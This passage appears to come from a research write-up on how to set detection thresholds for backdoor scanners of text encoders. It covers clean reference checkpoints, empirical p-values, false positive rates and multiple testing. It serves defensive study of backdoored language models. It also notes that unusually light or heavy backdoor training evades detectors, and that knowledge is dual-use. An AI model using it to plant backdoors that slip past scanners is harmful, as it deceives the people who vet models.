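| Removing leading components | only with components from clean texts | unsuitable, because it mixes dimensions |
| Whitening | only with a large clean sample | unsuitable, because it mixes dimensions |
| Rank correlation | only to check a trigger after the search | unsuitable, because it discards the size of each value |

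Rank correlation can't guide a search like DECREE's, which makes gradual adjustments. A tiny adjustment usually leaves every rank unchanged, so the correlation doesn't show which direction to search in.

LMSanitator needs standardization, because centring has no effect on it. Subtracting the same vector from every output doesn't change the distances between them, or the entropy if LMSanitator computes it with a softmax over texts. Standardizing the outputs would give ordinary texts an average entropy of about 3.0, well below the thresholds of about 3.45, so even a strongly anisotropic RoBERTa could no longer come close to passing the entropy test without a trigger. The distance thresholds would need new values.

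For neuron tests, standardizing with the suspect model's own statistics is similar to BadActs, which already compares each neuron with its normal range. To find dimensions that changed after pretraining, the defender should instead use the mean and standard deviation from a trusted copy of the base model. None of these corrections affects a scanner that reads only the weights. They wouldn't help ABS much either, because changing an outlier dimension by one standard deviation has the same effect on the classifier's output whatever units the defender uses.

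## Setting a detection threshold from clean checkpoints

Correcting an encoder's embeddings brings the scan scores of clean checkpoints (saved models trusted to contain no planted backdoor) closer together, but the scores will still differ. A defender needs to know how much they vary before flagging a model. The distribution of scores over clean checkpoints is the scan's null distribution. Estimating it takes many checkpoints, and few suitable ones are public.

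### Sentences can't replace models

Suppose a defender measures the average cosine similarity of one clean BERT on 10,000 independent sentence pairs and gets 0.640. If single pairs vary with a standard deviation of 0.10, this average has a standard error of about 0.10 / √10,000, or 0.001. A suspect model measured the same way then scores 0.690, which is higher by about 35 standard errors of the difference.

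That looks damning, but the standard error covers only the choice of sentences. If clean BERTs from separate training runs have a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), two of them differ by at least 0.05 about 48% of the time. The variance of a model's score has two parts:

variance = σ²(models) + σ²(texts) / N

N is the number of text pairs. A larger N shrinks only the second part. The gap in this example is about as large as the one Zhao and colleagues reported between their backdoored and clean BERT models on ordinary text.

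Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, calibrate TRODO, a scanner for image classifiers, on a single clean model. TRODO slightly alters pictures unlike the training data to make the classifier more confident. A large rise in confidence suggests a backdoor. To set the threshold, they measure the rises for 50 pictures in the clean model, fit a normal distribution after a transformation, and choose a value that 50 such rises would all stay below 95% of the time. For an ordinary normal distribution, this is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

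The 95% applies to pictures in one classifier, so it doesn't imply that 5% of clean classifiers will fail. The spread between classifiers could be narrower or much wider. TRODO classified 90.7% of models correctly in one of the team's own sets of tests but only 61.3% in round 11 of TrojAI. Those figures combine missed backdoors with false alarms, so they don't show how many clean models it flagged. The team had trained 160 clean models for each combination of dataset and label mapping, enough to set a threshold from models instead of pictures.

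### Choosing the reference models

The MultiBERTs are probably the best public source of independent clean encoders. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times, with different starting weights and a different order of training data, to separate facts about one saved model from facts about the training procedure. A defender setting a scanner's threshold faces the same problem, because measuring only Google's BERT doesn't show which of its properties other BERTs would share. No table of anisotropy for all 25 models seems to exist, but the models are public, so anyone could measure it.

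Other reference sets capture different variation:

| Reference set | Variation it captures | What it can't show | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed base model | none, since it gives one score | how far a clean derivative may differ | direct comparison with the suspect |
| Benign fine-tunes of that base | task, data, fine-tuning seed and settings | differences between pretraining runs | a suspect with a verified base |
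| Independent pretraining seeds | starting weights and data order | other training data or designs | a suspect pretrained from scratch by the same recipe |
| Other architectures | design, vocabulary and training data | the normal range for one design | checking whether a threshold transfers |

The release also includes 140 checkpoints saved during training, but these come from only five of the runs. They show how a statistic develops over time but add no new pretraining seeds.

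Most clean models in scanner papers are fine-tunes. For each architecture, for example, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned 120 clean models from one downloaded encoder. The 1,800 clean models in *Assimilation Matters* vary even less, because they were all fine-tuned on the same collection of captions with the same batch size.

Such models carry less information about an architecture than their number suggests. Let ρ be the share of the variance in clean scores that comes from the base model. For estimating the average clean score, m fine-tunes of one base are then worth about

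m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent models. For 120 fine-tunes, this is 9.3 if ρ is 0.1 and 2.0 if ρ is 0.5. Adding more fine-tunes never raises it above 1/ρ.

This isn't a flaw if the suspect is a fine-tune of the same base, because variation between pretraining runs is then irrelevant and the defender only needs to know how far fine-tuning can move the score. Wei and colleagues' clean models are a reasonable reference for users of those four encoders, but they can't establish a false positive rate for RoBERTa-base models in general.

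### What fine-tuning changes

Nobody seems to have measured the anisotropy of many encoders before and after ordinary fine-tuning. Short fine-tuning seems to leave outlier dimensions in place, since the fine-tuned BERTs that Kovaleva and colleagues tested still relied on them.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can change the LayerNorm parameters only slightly. Kovaleva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, a batch size of 64 and four passes through the data. For RTE, which has 2,490 training examples, that makes about 156 steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so the total change is roughly 0.008 at most, compared with 1.234 for BERT's largest bias in layer 11. For MNLI, which has about 393,000 examples, the same calculation allows a change of up to 1.2, but only if a weight moved in the same direction at nearly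 every step.

Anisotropy could change more than any single parameter, because it depends on all the weights together. It also depends on the training objective. In Ono and colleagues' data, a BERT with added contrastive training was far less anisotropic than their plain BERT, though the two may not have started from the same base model. Sentiment classifiers would therefore be a poor reference set for a fine-tuned search encoder.

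Heavy training can also move a model's weight statistics outside the range of the reference set. Yan and colleagues found this in backdoored models, and equally heavy training would presumably also shift a clean model's statistics a lot.

### Comparing a suspect with its base

If the defender has a trusted copy of the base model, the natural statistic is the difference between the suspect's score and the base's score. Suppose scores vary across pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, as before, and fine-tuning adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.01. Scores of fine-tuned models from many different bases then have a standard deviation of 0.051, while differences from each model's own base have a standard deviation of only 0.01. A backdoor that raises the score by 0.04 therefore shifts the raw score by 0.8 standard deviations and the difference by 4.

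Sellam and colleagues recommend the same kind of pairing for experiments that apply a change to each of several pretrained models. Comparing each changed model with its own original removes much of the variation between seeds.

Subtraction doesn't change the result for a single score if all the reference models share the suspect's base, because it lowers every score by the same amount. It helps when the defender wants to pool a few fine-tunes from each of several bases. Pooling assumes that fine-tuning moves the bases by similar amounts. A trusted model can also guide the search itself, as in AMDET, which detected no backdoored models when tested without its anchor model.

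The comparison fails if the suspect doesn't come from the claimed base. In the example, flagging differences above 0.02 gives a false positive rate of 2.3%. If the suspect is clean but comes from another pretraining run, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.071 and the false positive rate rises to 39%. An alarm would then be evidence of a false claim about the model's origin, not of a trigger.

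A model's name doesn't establish its origin, since two repositories have distributed BERT-base checkpoints with different outlier positions. The defender can check the origin by comparing weights position by position. A normal fine-tune should have nearly the same weights as its base, while separately pretrained models should show little correspondence. If the "trusted" base is backdoored too, the paired scores may look normal, so the defender should obtain the base from its original developer and verify the file.

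Some encoders have no clean base, such as a new one that a company pretrained from scratch. The defender could train similar encoders, but one MultiBERT took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, or about 1,728 chip-hours, so 99 would take about 171,000. Without comparable models, a defender can compare the encoder's score with those of other designs but can't calculate a meaningful p-value for it.

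### Empirical p-values

With n clean models and one suspect, the defender can calculate a p-value by counting:

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as extreme as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

If the suspect is clean and comparable with the n clean models, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The added 1 counts the suspect itself. Without that 1, a suspect that scored higher than every clean model would have a p-value of 0, which a finite sample can't justify.

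The number of clean models limits how small p can be. With 25 MultiBERTs, the smallest possible value is 1/26, or 3.8%. If one clean model scores at least as high as the suspect, p doubles to 7.7%. A 5% level needs at least 19 clean models, a 1% level needs 99 and a 0.1% level needs 999. If unusually high and low scores both count as suspicious, the defender has to double the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, so 25 MultiBERTs are too few for a 5% level.

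These levels are averages over all the reference sets a defender might have drawn. A defender who flags anything above the highest of 25 clean scores has a false positive rate of 3.8% on average, but one such defender in 20 will draw low-scoring models by chance and have a true rate above 11%. With 99 clean models, the average rate is 1%, and one defender in 20 has a rate above 3%.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap measures this kind of uncertainty. It draws seeds at random from the available ones, allowing repeats, and separately does the same for the test examples. It then recalculates the result and repeats the process many times. A defender could use it to estimate how accurately 25 models and 2,000 sentences determine the average clean score. It is less useful for setting a strict threshold, because a resampled set of models never contains a score higher than the highest one observed.

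### When the suspect isn't comparable

The counting argument assumes that a clean suspect is exchangeable with the reference models, meaning that all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely. The models don't have to be independent, but a clean suspect must not differ systematically from the reference models.

Comparing a fine-tuned suspect with raw encoders can break this assumption. Suppose a threshold has a false positive rate of 5% on raw encoders, and fine-tuning raises the score by one standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, 26% of clean fine-tuned models exceed the threshold. If fine-tuning lowers the score by the same amount, only 0.4% do, but a backdoor that the scan would have detected 95% of the time is now missed about a quarter of the time.

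The defender can make the reference models comparable to the suspect again by fine-tuning each one as the suspect's developer did, with a similar task, amount of data and learning rate. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned every MultiBERT five times per task and averaged the results, which suits a study of average performance. For calibration, the defender should use the score from a single fine-tuning run per seed, because the suspect was fine-tuned only once and an average of five runs varies less than a single run.

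Even Google's original BERT may not be exchangeable with the MultiBERTs, because Sellam and colleagues trained theirs on a more recent collection of text, for more steps and with long sequences from the start. The original outperformed all 25 MultiBERTs on QQP, a task about duplicate questions, and did worse than they did on SQuAD, a question-answering test. If the models were exchangeable, it would come first or last on any given task 7.7% of the time. That is 0.8 such results on average over eight language-understanding tasks and two versions of SQuAD, so two or three aren't strong evidence of a real difference. Because the training differed, a defender who uses the MultiBERTs to judge a descendant of Google's BERT should still treat the p-value as approximate.

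### How certain is a false positive rate?

LMSanitator's zero false positives in 60 scans of BERT-base still leave room for a false positive rate of about 5%. If the true rate is q and the scans are independent, the chance of no false positives is (1 − q)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

This is a one-sided limit. The usual two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side and runs from 0 to 6.0%.

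Nine of 60 scans of RoBERTa-base were false positives, a rate of 15%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval, which contains the rates that make this result reasonably likely, runs from 7.1% to 26.6%. There would be a 2.5% chance of nine or more false positives if the true rate were 7.1%, and the same chance of nine or fewer if it were 26.6%. The 15% estimate could therefore be off by about a factor of two in either direction.

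Both intervals are too narrow because the scans weren't independent. Wei and colleagues drew 30 of the 120 clean models separately for each attack. The 60 [CLS] scans seem to combine two of these draws, which would share 7.5 models on average. The intervals also don't apply to encoders from other pretraining runs.

### Neural Cleanse's anomaly index

Some scanners avoid clean reference models altogether by looking for an outlier within the suspect. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that turns pictures of other classes into each label in turn. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target. The anomaly index measures how unusual a label's patch size is:

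index = |size − median of all sizes| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The denominator is the same scaled median absolute deviation (MAD) as in the neuron tests. If patch sizes are normally distributed, only 4.6% of labels should have an index above 2, or 2.3% if only small patches count.

That rate applies to each label. A clean model with ten independent labels would have at least one suspiciously small patch about 21% of the time, and a model with 100 labels about 90% of the time. With only two labels, such as spam and not spam, the two patch sizes are equally far from their median, so the index is always 0.67 and the scanner can never flag the model.

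Sizes that aren't normally distributed cause further errors. Here are two other distributions, with the share of values that exceed each index:

| Distribution | Index above 2 | Index above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4.6% | 0.27% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Skewed (exponential) | 12.0% | 5.9% |

In the heavy-tailed case, a threshold of 3 produces about 16 times as many false alarms as it would under a normal distribution. In the skewed case, all the values with an index above 2 are unusually large. Even a patch of size zero has an index of only 0.97, so a scanner looking for small patches would miss every backdoor.

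For encoders, 25 clean scores can't show whether the same assumption holds in the extreme tail, where a fitted normal curve yields p-values far below 3.8%. An average cosine also can't exceed 1. If clean RoBERTas averaged 0.954 with a standard deviation of 0.02 (again an invented figure), a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be 1.014, which no model could reach. The empirical p-value avoids this problem but needs more models.

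### Most alarms may be false

A scanner with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

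Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or 1.9%, have a backdoor. The scan is still informative, because a flagged model is about 19 times as likely to have a backdoor as an average one, and a model that passes is about one-nineteenth as likely.

This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because about half of their models are usually backdoored. In such a set, 95% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. LMSanitator has an overall detection rate of about 92% and a false positive rate of 6%. At those rates, only 1.5% of its flags would be correct if one model in 1,000 had a backdoor. Nobody knows the true proportion of backdoored models in public repositories, so a defender should try several plausible values.

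A second scan of the flagged models can remove many false positives. If it has the same error rates as the first scan and its mistakes are independent, about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones remain flagged, so 27% of the remaining flags are correct. But anisotropy could cause both scans to make the same mistakes. Two collapse tests on the same uncorrected embeddings might flag nearly the same clean models, in which case the second would add very little. A follow-up test should depend on something else, such as whether a trigger made of real words changes the output.

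### Testing many layers and statistics

A defender might compute three statistics in each of BERT-base's 12 layers, which makes 36 tests. If each test has a false positive rate of 5% and the tests are independent, a clean model fails at least one of them 84% of the time. Layers of one model are strongly related, so the real figure is probably lower but still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then needs a p-value of 0.14% or less, which takes at least 719 clean models. With the 25 MultiBERTs, no result could be significant.

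Combining the tests into one statistic needs far fewer models. The defender standardizes each of the 36 results by subtracting that statistic's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A model's combined score is the largest of its 36 standardized values. Ranking the suspect's combined score among those of the clean models gives a single p-value, which is valid no matter how closely the layers are related.

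The defender must score the suspect and the clean models in the same way. If the means and standard deviations come only from the 25 clean models, a clean suspect will tend to look more extreme than those models, because its own score wasn't used to calculate them. The defender can avoid this by calculating the means and standard deviations from all 26 models together or from a separate set of clean models.

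A defender who tries several corrections, batches of sentences or numbers of restarts and reports the most alarming result has also run multiple tests. The defender should either make these choices in advance or repeat the whole selection on every clean model.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Lowering the false positive rate also lowers the detection rate, especially for weak backdoors. The figures below assume that clean and backdoored scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The strong backdoor raises the score by 3.29 standard deviations and the weak one by 2:

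| False positive rate | Clean models needed | Strong backdoor detected | Weak backdoor detected | Flags correct if 1 model in 1,000 has the strong backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 64% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 83% | 37% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 58% | 14% | 37% |

At the strictest level, more than a third of the flags are correct, but the scan misses 42% of the strong backdoors and 86% of the weak ones.

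The attacker influences how strong the signal is. Yan and colleagues compared backdoors from ordinary training with those from unusually light or heavy training, using three detectors, three kinds of trigger and two datasets. Light training made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations, and so did heavy training. Accuracy on clean text barely changed, so an ordinary performance test wouldn't reveal the difference.

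The reasons differed by detector. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, light training left the model less certain of the attacker's label even with the true trigger present, so a search could find the trigger but still give it an unconvincing score. A stricter threshold would make that problem worse. Heavy training removed most of the gradient that guides a search towards the trigger, and a looser threshold wouldn't help much if the search never finds it. These backdoors were in RoBERTa classifiers with a known task, and the effect on task-agnostic backdoors may differ.

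A scanner paper's detection rate applies to the attacks its researchers chose. A defender should set the threshold on clean models, then estimate sensitivity on backdoors of several strengths. Tuning the threshold on a few backdoored models, as Wei and colleagues did, does not reliably control the false positive rate or the false negative rate.

### A calibration procedure

The following procedure combines the points above. No one seems to have tested it as a whole on text encoders.

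1. Establish where the suspect comes from. Get the claimed base from its original developer, verify the file, and check that the suspect's weights resemble it.
2. Fix the scan before looking at the suspect's results, including the layer, the output ([CLS], mask token or average), the correction, the number of restarts and the direction that counts as suspicious.
3. Choose a false positive rate α, taking into account how rare backdoors are likely to be and how many false alarms the team can investigate. This requires at least 1/α − 1 clean models.
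4. Build the reference set. If the base is verified, fine-tune many trusted copies with different data, seeds and settings that resemble the suspect's. Otherwise, use independently pretrained models of the same design and fine-tune each one once, if the suspect is fine-tuned.
5. Keep some clean models aside. Use one group to tune the scanner, another to set the threshold and a third to check the false positive rate.
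6. Run the identical scan with the same texts on the suspect and on every model in the threshold group. Combine multiple layers or statistics into one score per model.
7. Compute the empirical p-value and flag the suspect if it is no greater than α. If the reference set is too small for the chosen level, report the smallest p-value it could have produced.
8. Plant backdoors of different types and strengths in other copies and measure how many the fixed threshold detects.
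9. Investigate a flagged model with a test that doesn't share the first scan's weaknesses, and recalibrate whenever the architecture, the scanner settings or the type of fine-tuning changes.

Smaller teams could share much of this work. If a public table listed scan statistics for the 25 MultiBERTs, defenders would not each have to repeat the measurements. Step 4 would also take much less work if repositories hosted benign fine-tunes. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models that had reference sets, so BERT-sized encoders are a good place to start.

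### What a scanner paper should report

Readers can judge a false positive rate only if they know which clean models produced it. A paper on a new scanner should therefore give:

- the number of independent pretraining runs behind the clean models, separately from the number of fine-tunes
- the false positives for each architecture and output, with exact intervals that allow for shared bases
- every clean model's score, so that others can set their own thresholds
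- the anisotropy and outlier dimensions of each clean model at the layer that the scanner reads
- which models the researchers used to tune the settings, and whether any of them reappear in the test
- the number of layers, statistics and restarts behind each verdict
- detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, for backdoors of several strengths
- the expected share of correct flags when backdoors are rare

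If other researchers had both the scores and the geometry of each clean model, they could check whether the most anisotropic encoders are the ones that scanners wrongly flag.
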